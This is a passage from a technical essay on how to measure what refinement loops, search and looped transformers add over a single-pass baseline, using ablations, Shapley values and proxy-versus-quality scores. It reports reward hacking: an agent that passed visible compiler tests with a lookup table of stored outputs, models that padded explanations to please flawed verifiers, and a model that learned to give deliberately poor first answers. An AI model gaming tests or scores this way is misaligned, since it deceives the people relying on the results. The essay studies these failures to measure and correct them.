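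Mokhtari and colleagues take this as evidence that the loop works as designed, but their other ablations suggest a different reading. Keeping all six steps but halving their size reduced accuracy to 4.6%, so the output layer appears to depend on the representation having moved a particular distance. Removing the pull toward nearby words, which is half of what each step does, lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. The 32 points lost by stopping after two steps are therefore not a good estimate of what the other four contribute. Estimating that would require a network trained to stop after two steps.

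Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, show how large the distortion can be. They trained small looped transformers on invented biographies, then measured how well facts such as a person's employer could be read out after each loop. They scored each readout in bits of improvement over guessing evenly among the possible values, so a negative score is worse than guessing. They compared models trained only on the last loop's prediction with models trained on every loop's prediction. The latter also had a separate normalization layer for each loop, but the models were otherwise matched. For some readouts they used a fitted lens, a small decoder trained to translate the state at one depth into a form the output layer can use.

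| Training and readout | After the first loop | After the last loop | Apparent value of later loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop only, model's own output layer | −94.1 to −1.2 bits | about 8.9 | 10 to 103 bits |
| Last loop only, fitted lens | −0.6 to 5.3 bits | about 8.9 | 3.6 to 9.5 bits |
| Every loop, model's own output layer | about 8.9 bits | about 8.9 | at most 0.02 bits |

All the models end up performing about equally well on the facts, but the later loops appear to contribute anything from almost nothing to 103 bits. A fitted lens removes much of the exaggeration. The lens could also add information of its own, so Massoli and colleagues tested it on people who were absent from all training. Its predictions were worse than guessing at every depth, which is reassuring but, as they acknowledge, doesn't completely rule out the problem.

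Lenses can also mislead when they are fitted to too few depths. Wang and Reid also studied Huginn, a model that repeats a four-layer core 16 times, and found that each lens was reliable only within one or two repetitions of the depth it was fitted to. With lenses fitted to only four of the repetitions, concepts seemed to build up steadily as the model ran. When they fitted a lens to every repetition, the amount of readable content was roughly flat through the middle of the run.

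When stopping early gives poor answers, either the stopping rule or the intermediate answers could be at fault. Popescu and colleagues tell these apart by forcing the model to answer at each depth, regardless of the stopping rule. One of their models, trained on arithmetic puzzles together with a learned stopping rule, was right 75.4% of the time using the rule and 76.1% when it ran all six loops, so better stopping could hardly have helped. A model trained without a learned rule reached 100% after an average of 1.26 loops by stopping once it was confident.

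### A gain that depended on knowing the answer

Stopping rules caused a larger error in a study of visual grounding, the task of drawing a box around the object a phrase describes. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) built a loop around Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that processes images and text. The model proposes a box, then receives the image with that box drawn in red and an instruction to find and correct its errors. The correction step runs twice, so the model produces three boxes. The researchers first trained the model on examples of corrections, then used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded a good final box.

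A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. On 505 test images, the original model got 79.6% right with one attempt. The trained loop scored 82.0%, a gain of 2.4 points or about 12 images, and an earlier version of the paper concluded that the loop worked.

But for each image, the evaluation had kept whichever of the three boxes was closest to the true one. A user doesn't have the true box, so Tripathy and Krishnan rescored the same boxes using rules that a real system could follow:

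| Rule for choosing a box | Accuracy after training on corrections | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the true box | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| First box (no refinement) | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Stop when two successive boxes mostly overlap | 64.4% | 75.6% |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Box the model considers likeliest to be correct | 72.3% | 76.2% |

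Every usable rule that used refinement did worse than keeping the first box. The best of these, which relied on the model's own judgment, lost 7.3 points after the first stage of training and 3.2 after the second. Reinforcement learning made the loop less harmful, largely by teaching the model to change its first box less.

This inflation arose because the evaluator chose among the boxes afterwards, with access to the true answer. It didn't come from exploiting a learned score, since the measure of each box was accurate and the loop didn't use it to choose the boxes. The evaluator's choice can never score below the first box, so even random changes would appear to help whenever one of them happened to land in the right place. Setting the stopping rule before looking at the answers fixes this, but a more accurate measure of quality would not.

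The model's confidence was a poor guide to which of its boxes was best, with a correlation of only about 0.22 between confidence in a box and how well it fitted. About two-thirds of the images had a good first box, and the model trained only on corrections made that box worse 63% of the time. On the hardest fifth of images, even using the true answer to choose the best box raised the average overlap only from 0.10 to 0.20, which is usually still a miss.

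To find out whether the model used the drawn box at all, Tripathy and Krishnan kept its first written answer and changed only the picture before one refinement. The first boxes had an average overlap with the truth of 0.72 after the first stage of training and 0.71 after the second. After refinement, the averages were:

| Box drawn on the image | Overlap with the truth after training on corrections | Overlap with the truth after reinforcement learning |
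|---|---|---|
| The model's own first box | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The true box | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| The true box mirrored to the wrong place | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Showing the model the right answer barely helped. Tripathy and Krishnan conclude that the loop doesn't use the drawn box, which is a slight overstatement because the mirrored box did make the answers worse. The prompt also tells the model to look for errors in the red box, so it presents even a perfect box as something to correct. Still, a loop that depended on visual feedback should have responded much more strongly. Comparing only the first and last boxes would not have revealed this weak response.

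In an early version of the training, the researchers made practice examples by randomly shifting true boxes, so each example began with an artificially bad first box. The model learned to imitate these bad boxes and gave deliberately poor first answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers fixed this by using the original model's mistakes as starting points. Without the fix, the loop's measured gain from first to last box would have included repairing damage that its training had caused.

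The untrained model raises a similar issue. Its accuracy was 79.6% with one attempt, but when it was prompted to refine its boxes, the last box was only 17.0% accurate. The paper describes another figure, 48.7%, as the accuracy of the best of the three boxes. The best of three can't be less accurate than the first, so if that description is right, the first box was at most 48.7% accurate under the new prompt. Some of the drop would then be due to the prompt rather than the refinements.

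The study covers one small model and only two refinements per image, so it isn't evidence that refinement can't help with this task. A separately trained checker might recognize the better boxes.

### Deleting a step and rerunning the rest

Stopping early removes every step after the stopping point. To test one step in the middle, we can delete it and rerun everything that follows. For example, to test a sentence in written reasoning, researchers keep the text before it, have the model write many new continuations, and compare the final answers with those from continuations that include the sentence.

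*Thought Anchors* (2025) found that when a sentence is removed and the model continues from that point, it often writes much the same sentence again, because the preceding reasoning leaves little else to write. The comparison is then between two versions of the same step. Counting only continuations whose replacement sentence has a clearly different meaning avoids this.

Even then, the deleted idea may reappear a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) counts how many times researchers have to remove an idea before it stops reappearing, and measures the effect of removing it using only continuations in which it never returns. The second measure is a cleaner test of the idea, but continuations that avoid an obvious idea may be unusual in other ways.

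Both papers measure how much the distribution of final answers changes. A large change shows that a step influenced the answers, for better or worse. To measure its contribution, we also have to check whether the answers were better with the step than without it.

### Discounting an exploit and barring it

When a step is an exploit, there are two reasonable ways to calculate what the loop would have achieved without it, and they can give very different results. For example, in one SpecBench run, Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex agent write a C compiler, with AIDE's tree search choosing among versions by their scores on the visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. A later version only recognized the visible test programs and looked up their outputs in a 2,900-line table, which the agent had filled in by running those programs through an existing compiler.

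| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Proxy bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE returned the lookup table, which scored 44 points higher than the genuine compiler on the visible tests and 43 points lower on the held-out ones.

Discounting the exploited answer means accepting what the loop returned and counting only its quality, which is 0%. The corrected contribution measures this, and it is the right figure for someone who has to use the program. The genuine compiler doesn't count because the loop discarded it.

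Barring the exploit means preventing it and running the loop again. This shows what the same search could achieve with better tests, which makes it more useful for deciding whether to repair the loop or abandon it. We can roughly estimate the result from the recorded versions. If we remove the lookup table and the genuine compiler is the best remaining version by visible score, AIDE returns a program that passes 43% of the held-out tests. A real rerun might do better, because the agent would have more steps to work on the compiler, or worse, because it could find another exploit, much as a deleted idea can return in written reasoning. If the single pass could use the same exploit, we should bar it there too.

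Subtracting the held-out score from the visible score can't replace either calculation. Across AIDE runs on this task, the gap between the two scores ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. The gaps of zero came from programs that didn't work at all.

### Replacing or swapping the score

Some of a loop's gain may come from making many attempts rather than from the score that guides them. We can test this by giving the loop shuffled scores, or the same score for every candidate, while keeping the number of attempts and evaluations the same. In best-of-N selection, a constant score means choosing at random, so the expected quality is the same as for a single draw. In a revision loop, the expected quality can still differ from that of a single draw, because the loop changes the answer even when the score carries no information.

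*GREP* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind with computer-generated rooms. A model revised five room layouts three times each, with no feedback, scores alone or a full written report. The starting layouts scored 0.585 on average. Across the three revisions, the average was 0.552 with no feedback, 0.565 with scores alone and 0.626 with the report. Compared with no feedback, scores alone added 0.013, with a standard error of 0.012, and the report added 0.074, with a standard error of 0.027.

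The first two averages are lower than the starting score, so revision without good feedback made the rooms slightly worse. Revising with the report therefore scores 0.074 higher than blind revision but only 0.041 higher than leaving the room alone, and only the second figure measures the whole loop's contribution. Both figures come from the study's own automated scoring, so they measure improvement on the proxy.

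Feedback can contain several kinds of information, and a placebo that replaces it may remove only some of them. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studied loops that write software tests. The real feedback listed which faulty programs each test input had caught. The placebo feedback had the same format and density of results but scrambled the matches between inputs and programs. Both kinds of feedback also included overall progress. A difference between the two loops therefore measures the value of the detailed matches, and a placebo loop that does well may still be learning from the totals. To measure the effect of extra attempts, the paper uses another control that draws the same number of test inputs without feedback.

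We can also keep the score and replace the part that proposes changes. *RosettaSearch* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model edits protein designs. The control made random edits instead, using the same starting designs, scoring budget and number of edits, as well as information about which regions scored badly. Its best result was usually the original design. Extra attempts and information about where to edit were not enough to produce the gain, so the language model's choice of edits mattered, at least for the scores that guided the search.

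Some of a loop's scoring may be unnecessary. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), a search that tested each candidate on a random subset of the questions found candidates nearly as good as those from a search that used every question. Most of the improvement came in early iterations, so an ablation that removes only late evaluations could make the score look unnecessary even if the search had depended on it earlier.

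Swapping in another scorer can mean rescoring the existing answers or rerunning the loop under the new scorer. *StorySpark* (2026) does the first. One language model guided a search for story ideas, and a second later rated the finished ideas. Because both rated the same ideas, any difference between the ratings comes from the judges, which helps to estimate proxy bias. Rerunning the search with the second judge would produce new ideas, as in the image experiments where each verifier chose its own winners. This would show which judge is the better guide, but only if a third measure scored both sets of ideas.

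### When steps depend on each other

The effects of removing steps one at a time usually don't add up to the effect of the whole loop. Suppose step A finds errors in a draft and step B rewrites it. Either step alone raises quality by 2 points, but together they raise it by 8, because B is much more useful when A has already found the errors. Removing either step therefore lowers the gain from 8 points to 2, a loss of 6. The two losses add up to 12, although the whole loop gained only 8.

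Redundant steps cause the opposite error. If either step alone adds 8 points and both together still add 8, removing only one doesn't lower the score. Someone who tested them separately might conclude that both are useless, remove both, and lose the whole gain.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the total so that the parts do add up. We add the steps one at a time in every possible order and average what each step contributes when it arrives. In the first example, A adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 4. B also gets 4, and the total is 8. In the redundant example, each step adds 8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so again each gets 4. For $n$ steps, the value of step $i$ is

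$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other steps, $|S|$ is the number of steps in it, and $v(S)$ is the gain from running only those steps.

Shapley values calculated on the proxy add up to the naive contribution, and those calculated on quality add up to the corrected one. The difference between a step's two values is its share of the change in proxy bias. Suppose the 8 points in the first example were a proxy gain, and quality rose by 2 points with either step alone but only 3 with both. Each step then has a Shapley value of 4 on the proxy and 1.5 on quality. Neither step raises proxy bias alone, but together they raise it by 5 points, so each step's share is 2.5.

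Real systems have such interactions. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system with three roles worth 3, 11 and 0 points by a Shapley-style calculation. Removing each role on its own lowered the score by 0, 8 and 0 points, because some of the work overlapped. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language model agents. It found 183 cases in which a component was worth more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. Under those conditions, choosing components one by one according to which helps most at the time is unreliable.

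*SkillShapley* (2026) tested whether Shapley values identify the important steps in written instructions for agents. On three tasks, deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values reduced performance faster than deleting the steps ranked highest by one-at-a-time removal or by each step's value on its own.

The main drawback is the number of combinations to run. Five steps have 32, but 20 have more than a million, so longer loops require sampling combinations or grouping similar steps. Some combinations also can't run, because a rewriting step may need the error report from the step before it. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) avoids this by replacing each of an agent's four modules with a default version instead of deleting it. The resulting values are relative to that default, and a better default would make them smaller.

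Shapley values are also the wrong figure for some decisions. In the first example, A has a Shapley value of 4, but a team that deletes A and keeps B will lose 6 points, so the ordinary removal effect is the better guide to that choice.

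## Choosing the single-pass baseline when the network was trained with the loop

Step ablations change the loop and leave the network's weights alone. But many systems also use the loop during training, so the weights already reflect it when someone switches it off. A chess network that learned from its own searches plays differently from one that never had a search to learn from, and "the answer without the loop" could mean either network's first choice. There are three reasonable baselines:

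| Baseline | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with the loop switched off | What would we lose by turning the loop off now? | Training may have made the single pass unusually good or unusually bad |
| A network trained without the loop | What did the loop add, including its effect on training? | The two networks may also differ in how much training they had |
| A single-pass system given equal compute | Was the loop a good use of the computation? | A weak competitor flatters the loop |

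The first two baselines differ by whatever the loop did to the network during training. Let $Q(m,k)$ be the quality of a network trained with up to $m$ passes through the loop and run with $k$. For a system that uses 16,

$$Q(16,16)-Q(1,1) = \bigl[Q(16,1)-Q(1,1)\bigr] + \bigl[Q(16,16)-Q(16,1)\bigr].$$

The left side is the loop's contribution relative to a network trained without it. The last bracket is the loop's contribution relative to the network trained with the loop but run with it switched off. The other bracket is how much training with the loop improved the single pass.

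### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter network that solves the same kind of grid puzzles as the Tiny Recursive Model. It produces an answer, then either stops or feeds its intermediate state back in for another round. HRM poses the same baseline problem as a refinement loop, though it isn't strictly one because its rounds don't optimize a score for the answer.

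HRM's developers reported 41% accuracy on a public set of puzzles and credited a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out details. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmark, tested this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of a hidden set, an impressive score for a model of its size. The two-module design explains little of this performance, and the outer loop explains much more. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters came within about 5 points of HRM when it replaced the two modules.

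In one experiment, ARC Prize changed the maximum number of rounds in training and used the same maximum at test time. Going from one round to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. In another experiment, ARC Prize trained a network with up to 16 rounds and then ran it with 1, 4, 8 or 16. This network, when run for one round, beat the one trained with a single round by more than 15 points. Running it for more rounds added less than that.

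So $Q(16,1)-Q(1,1)$ is over 15 points, and $Q(16,16)-Q(16,1)$ is smaller. A team that compares HRM with a network trained without the loop will credit the loop with both gains, while a team that switches the loop off at test time will see only the smaller one. The network trained with 16 rounds and run once also did better than the one trained with two rounds and run twice, although only the latter refined anything at test time.

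The training method is a likely reason. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) explains that training compares every round's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights using only that round's calculations. This trains the first round to produce the right answer itself, not just a good starting point for later rounds. The Tiny Recursive Model, which got most of its accuracy from the first repetition in tests by Roye-Azar and colleagues, may have benefited in the same way. However, more rounds also mean more training signals per puzzle, so some of the 15 points could come from extra training rather than refinement. We could check this by training the single-round network until it has received as many signals.

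Even with a single pass, HRM takes substantial compute because new puzzles require new training. The network can only solve puzzles whose identifiers it has seen in training, so its training data include the worked examples from the test puzzles (but not their answers). ARC Prize's verified run on 100 hidden puzzles, which combined training and answering, took over nine hours.

### Three baselines in one experiment

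Language models that reuse their layers allow a comparison of all three baselines. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained small 6-layer models in which each layer can run several times in a row. Some were trained with two passes per layer, some with a random number from one to six, and some with a random number from two to four. Kolokolov also trained ordinary 6-layer and 12-layer models for comparison. The 12-layer model does about as much computation per token as a 6-layer model that runs every layer twice.

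The measure is the error in predicting new text, in units called nats, where lower is better. With two passes, the three looped models had nearly the same error, between 2.919 and 2.932. Subtracting each from the error of a baseline gives the contribution of the second pass:

| Passes used in training | Relative to the same model run once | Relative to an ordinary 6-layer model | Relative to an ordinary 12-layer model |
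|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2.037 | 0.032 | −0.101 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.069 | 0.019 | −0.114 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.675 | 0.024 | −0.109 |

The figures in the first column differ by a factor of 30 even though the models are about equally good. The large ones come from models that never trained with one pass, so switching the loop off makes them perform badly, much as stopping at an untrained depth does. When training sometimes stopped after one pass, the model learned to do most of its computation in that pass. We can see this in its gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the effect of each later pass. They fell to between 0.1 and 0.5, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the model trained with two to four passes.

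I would therefore give little weight to a large gain over a switched-off loop unless the network was also trained to work with a single pass. The 6-layer baseline is much more stable here. The 12-layer model beats all three looped models, but it has twice as many weights outside its vocabulary table, which matters on a device with little memory. Kolokolov also points out that looping may help with reasoning tasks in ways that prediction error doesn't capture.

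### What counts as equal compute

Equal compute can mean equal training compute or equal compute per answer. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) argues for equal training compute, since running a model four times per token during training quadruples the compute used. By this standard, the baseline for a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops should be an ordinary model with about 10.4 billion parameters.

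*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) focuses on the computation used per answer. It adds loops to existing language models and requires each looped model to pass two tests. The model must first beat a "twin" that had the same extra training without the loop. It must then beat the best unlooped result available for the same computation or less, which could come from letting the twin generate longer answers, for example.

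Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, passed both. It reached 48.3% accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for its twin, and stayed about 3 points ahead at equal compute. The looped models with 4 and 9 billion parameters didn't beat their twins. The 9-billion model scored up to 13 points higher than the 4-billion one on the harder tests, so the benchmarks left room for a gain.

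The twin also needs any easy improvement that the looped model gets. Small models often reason until they run out of space and never give an answer. A rule that cuts the reasoning short and forces an answer raised the 0.8-billion-parameter twin from about 44% to 54%, well above the looped model without the rule. With the rule applied to both at equal compute, the looped model scored 57.3% and the twin 54.8%. Applying it to only one of them would have either hidden the loop's gain or greatly exaggerated it.

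A baseline with the same compute as the loop is also poor if it uses that compute badly. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) trained models on a limited amount of text and then tested them on grammar. The looped model scored 76.16, which is 5.36 points above an unlooped 48-layer model that used the same compute per answer (70.80) but only 0.95 above the smallest unlooped model (75.21). The deeper models fitted their training text better and did worse on grammar, probably because they had too little text to learn from. The loop's gain is therefore 0.95 points if the baseline is the best unlooped model that uses no more compute, as in Sukthanker and Cameron's test.

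The difference in cost can be much larger for loops around commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refinement program raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on a harder set of grid puzzles from 31% to 54%, and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The 23-point difference fairly measures what a user gains by turning the program on. An equal-compute baseline would spend the same $31 on about 38 unrefined attempts and choose among them.

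### MuZero with and without search

The difference between a loop's value in training and its value at test time was already clear in game-playing systems. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict how a game will unfold instead of starting with the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019) trained its policy network to match the moves that tree search favored. The network's improved first guesses then guided later searches. After training, MuZero played Atari games well even when it took its moves straight from the policy network. The researchers suggested that the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

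Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured this in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* by separating MuZero's three uses of search: calculating what the policy network should learn, choosing moves while gathering training data, and choosing moves at test time. They switched these uses on and off in eight environments, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They scaled the rewards so that an untrained policy scores 0 and the full system scores 100.

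| Variant | Full search for learning targets | Search for gathering data | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No (looks one move ahead) | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | No (looks one move ahead) | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

The Learn+Data variant is MuZero with search switched off after training. The loop adds 9.7 points over that baseline and 53.3 over One-Step, which has almost no search at any stage. (Subtracting medians is valid here because the full system scores 100 in every environment.) Most of the gain from search therefore remains when search is switched off. Using search for learning targets and using it to gather data each improved on One-Step by about the same amount, and the two gains nearly add up to the gain from doing both.

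Search at test time was crucial in two environments, which the median does not show. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, the network alone scored 32.6. In Go it scored 55.5, winning 40% of games against a strong amateur-level program, compared with 72% for the full system. In the Atari game Hero, by contrast, the network alone scored 100.3.

Another experiment shows a search exploiting a learned score. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with one that does not use the policy network, but tries every move and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Performance dropped sharply, often to far below that of the policy network alone. It did so even when a perfect simulator replaced MuZero's predictions of the game, so the errors must have come from the value estimates. These are probably least accurate for moves that the policy rarely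 plays, and a search that tries every move will find the overrated ones.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness in MuZero's predictions of the game. The less likely a sequence of moves was under the policy that gathered the training data, the less accurately MuZero predicted its reward. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the system learned later, at least in two of the three games tested. The policy network partly protects the search from these errors by steering it toward familiar moves. Without that guidance, searches with the learned model failed completely in two of the games.

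This makes it hard to complete the comparison by adding search to a network that never trained with it. The search might fail because the network's predictions don't suit it, and we would learn little about how much search helps a network that has adapted to it. The gain from search also depends on when in training we measure it. He and colleagues found that MuZero played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. They suggest that the gains in the earlier study may have been small because the policies were already close to optimal.

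### Exploits in the single pass

Training on a loop's outputs can also teach the network to produce the exploits that the loop selects. Suppose one in 100 of the network's answers is wrong but contains an exploit that always gets the top score. Best-of-16 returns such an answer about 15% of the time. If we train the network to imitate the loop's outputs, about 15% of its single-pass answers will contain the exploit, and best-of-16 on the new network will return one of these answers about 92% of the time.

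Training directly on the proxy has a similar effect without running the loop. Moya and colleagues show that the outcome depends partly on how common exploits are at the start of training. When exploits were common, the share of accepted answers rose while the share of correct ones fell, but when exploits were rare, both rose for as long as the experiment ran. Training on a loop's outputs is riskier in this respect because selection has already made exploits more common.

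Once this has happened, the single pass is no longer a clean baseline. To see the effect, suppose the team in the earlier audit example goes on to train its network on the loop's outputs:

| Answer | Proxy pass rate | Share actually right | Proxy bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, single pass | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Original network, with loop | 85% | 68% | 17 points |
| Retrained network, single pass | 84% | 67% | 17 points |
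| Retrained network, with loop | 90% | 69% | 21 points |

For the retrained network, the loop's naive contribution is 6 points and its corrected contribution is 2, so the proxy seems to overstate the gain by only 4 points. Most of the proxy's bias is already present in the retrained network's single pass, so it cancels when the two scores are subtracted. Relative to the original network's single pass, the proxy rose by 30 points and quality by 14, an overstatement of 16 points.

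The single-pass and loop answers therefore both need an independent measure of quality. If the team audits only the loop's answers and trusts the proxy for the single pass, it will calculate 69 − 84 = −15 points and conclude that a slightly useful loop does serious harm. The team also can't reuse its audit of the original network. *No Free Checker* (2026) points out, in the case of robots, that training against a verifier changes the behavior the verifier later scores, so bias corrections need recalculating.

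### Training on verifiers with known flaws

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this kind of damage exactly. They trained a language model to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the user's role or the tool involved. A program can work out which features determine each decision, so the true score requires no human judgment. The score rewards citing those features and penalizes citing irrelevant ones. They then trained copies of the model on deliberately flawed versions of this score. A "sufficiency" verifier checked that the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and a "recall" verifier checked how many of the deciding features the explanation mentioned, but neither penalized citing irrelevant features.

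| Score used in training | True score before | True score after | Flawed score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score (two runs) | 0.731 | 0.838 and 0.905 | n/a |
| Sufficiency | 0.731 | 0.667 | 0.940 |
| Recall | 0.731 | 0.692 | 0.974 |

The models learned to pad their explanations with extra features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. One late explanation cited eight features when three decided the case. No loop was running at test time, so all of this exploitation is in the single pass.

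Suppose someone adds a loop that optimizes the sufficiency score. If the maximum score is 1, the naive contribution can't exceed 0.06. If the loop happened to remove the padding and bring the true score back to 0.731, its corrected contribution relative to the trained network would be 0.064. But the loop would only have repaired the damage from training, as with the image model that learned to give poor first boxes.

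A verifier's initial bias was a poor predictor of whether it would cause harm. A language model judge initially rated the answers at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, yet training on its ratings raised the true score to 0.865, about as high as training on the true score did. The judge mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this training method depends more on how answers compare with each other than on their absolute scores.

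The size of the damage is much less certain than its direction. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment with different software, models and settings, the result was worse than training on the true score in all ten runs, clearly so in seven. But the shortfall ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain the difference.

The padding also carried over to real security policies that the model had never seen. The model cited nearly every feature there and got the highest overall score of any version tested, because indiscriminate citing scores well on those policies. Only a separate measure of how many cited features were relevant revealed the problem. An independent measure can therefore miss an exploit that the network learned in training.

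A better verifier helps but may not be enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak verifier peaked at step 200, while one trained with a stronger verifier kept improving to the end. But a panel of reference judges still rejected some of the improvements that the stronger verifier credited.

### The same verifier in selection and in training

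A flawed verifier can do very different amounts of harm in the two roles. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the study that used damaged verifiers to choose among 32 answers, also trained the model on their verdicts. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2% through selection, and from 18.3% to 44.4% through training. The damaged verifiers kept these shares of the gain:

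| Verifier | Selection | Training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped at random | 14% | 61% and 83% (on a separate set of questions) |
| Checks only the answer's format | About 1% | 30% and 16% |

Random flips harm selection more than training, because a single wrong verdict can decide which answer is selected, while training averages over thousands of verdicts. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of them are flipped, the average reward for a right answer is still $1-2\epsilon$ higher than for a wrong one. The training method also rescales rewards within each group of answers, which removes most of the effect of the smaller gap. The network can't learn to exploit random errors, because they follow no pattern that it could reuse on the next question, unlike the errors of a verifier that ignores padding.

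Training on a verifier with 10% random errors produces nearly as good a single pass as training on a perfect verifier, which leaves less for selection to add. A baseline made by switching off selection would then understate the verifier's contribution, because most of it came through training.

The format checker was a less typical proxy because it understated the gain from training. The untrained model already used the right format 94% of the time, and training raised this to about 97%. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, both far below the 44.4% achieved with a perfect verifier. These runs first appeared to have nearly 100% accuracy at every step because the validation program was reusing the training reward. The true figures came from rescoring the answers with the correct grader. The comparison is fairly small, with one run for the perfect verifier and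 a model of only a billion parameters. Errors in a learned reward model may also be easier to exploit than random flips.

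## What the corrected contribution shows about where optimization happens

The claim that a loop produces the quality of a system's answers (the quality claim) is different from the claim that it exerts the system's optimization pressure, meaning that it does most of the searching for answers that score well (the optimization claim). If correcting for exploitation removes most of the loop's apparent gain, that doesn't by itself show that the loop was doing very little, or that the real optimization happens inside the network.

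Exploitation counts against the claim that a refinement loop improves quality, but not against the claim that it optimizes, because finding a score's errors is optimization too. For example, when AIDE's tree search replaced a real compiler with a table of stored outputs, it returned a much worse program with a much higher score.

### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring optimization in bits. Given a ranking of all possible outcomes by some preference, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached. A share of one quarter gives 2 bits, and a share of one thousandth gives about 10.

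In the best-of-16 example, where the proxy is quality plus an equally variable error, the winner's proxy score averages 2.50. About 3.9% of single draws score at least that high, which corresponds to 4.7 bits. The winner's quality averages 1.25, a level that 10.6% of single draws reach, which corresponds to 3.2 bits. An average draw already counts as 1 bit, since half of all draws are at least as good, so selection added about 3.7 bits on the proxy and 2.2 on quality.

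We can also rank the answers by their error. The winner's error averages 1.25 as well, so it has 3.2 bits in that ranking too. The loop optimized the proxy's mistakes exactly as hard as it optimized quality. (The two figures don't add up to 4.7 because they come from different rankings.)

Wahi's system with five possible answers is a more extreme case. With 4,096 candidates, the loop almost always returns the answer with the highest proxy score, which turns up once in 200 draws. Selecting that answer amounts to 7.6 bits of optimization on the proxy, but its quality is well below the average quality of a single draw.

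Measuring in bits requires only a ranking of answers, so it works even with an energy or an uncalibrated reward model. However, the result depends heavily on the baseline. The figures above compare the winner with the network's own answers. Suppose the baseline were instead random texts of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about $2^{3122}$ such texts. Even if $2^{1000}$ of them were as good as the network's single-pass answer, that answer would have more than 2,100 bits before any loop ran.

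Those 2,100 bits don't show that the network searches, either. The optimization may have happened once, during training, with the network now only applying the result. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers built once but which has to optimize each game separately. Commenters on the essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, and one distinguished power, which shows in the outcome, from effort, which depends on how the search works. This seriously limits the measure's use for locating optimization, because the same number of bits could come from a long search or from looking up a stored answer.

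### Reading the two gains together

| Gain on the proxy | Gain in quality | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The loop optimizes the score strongly, and the answers improve |
| Large | Small or negative | The loop optimizes the score strongly, mostly by finding its errors |
| Small | Large | The loop improves the answers in ways the score barely registers |
| Small | Small | The loop adds little to what this network already produces |

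When the first draft already exploits the score, as in the earlier chatbot example, the loop can improve quality a lot while raising the proxy score only a little. Rerunning the loop with shuffled scores would show whether the score had guided the revisions at all.

Gains may be small on both measures because the single pass is nearly as good as the task allows, or because the loop proposes poor revisions. Training with the loop may also have taught the network most of what the loop would find, as the results for MuZero and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model suggest.

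A large proxy gain shows that the loop exerts some optimization pressure. It doesn't show that the loop exerts most of the system's pressure, because neither gain measures how much the network exerts.

### From a weak loop to a searching network

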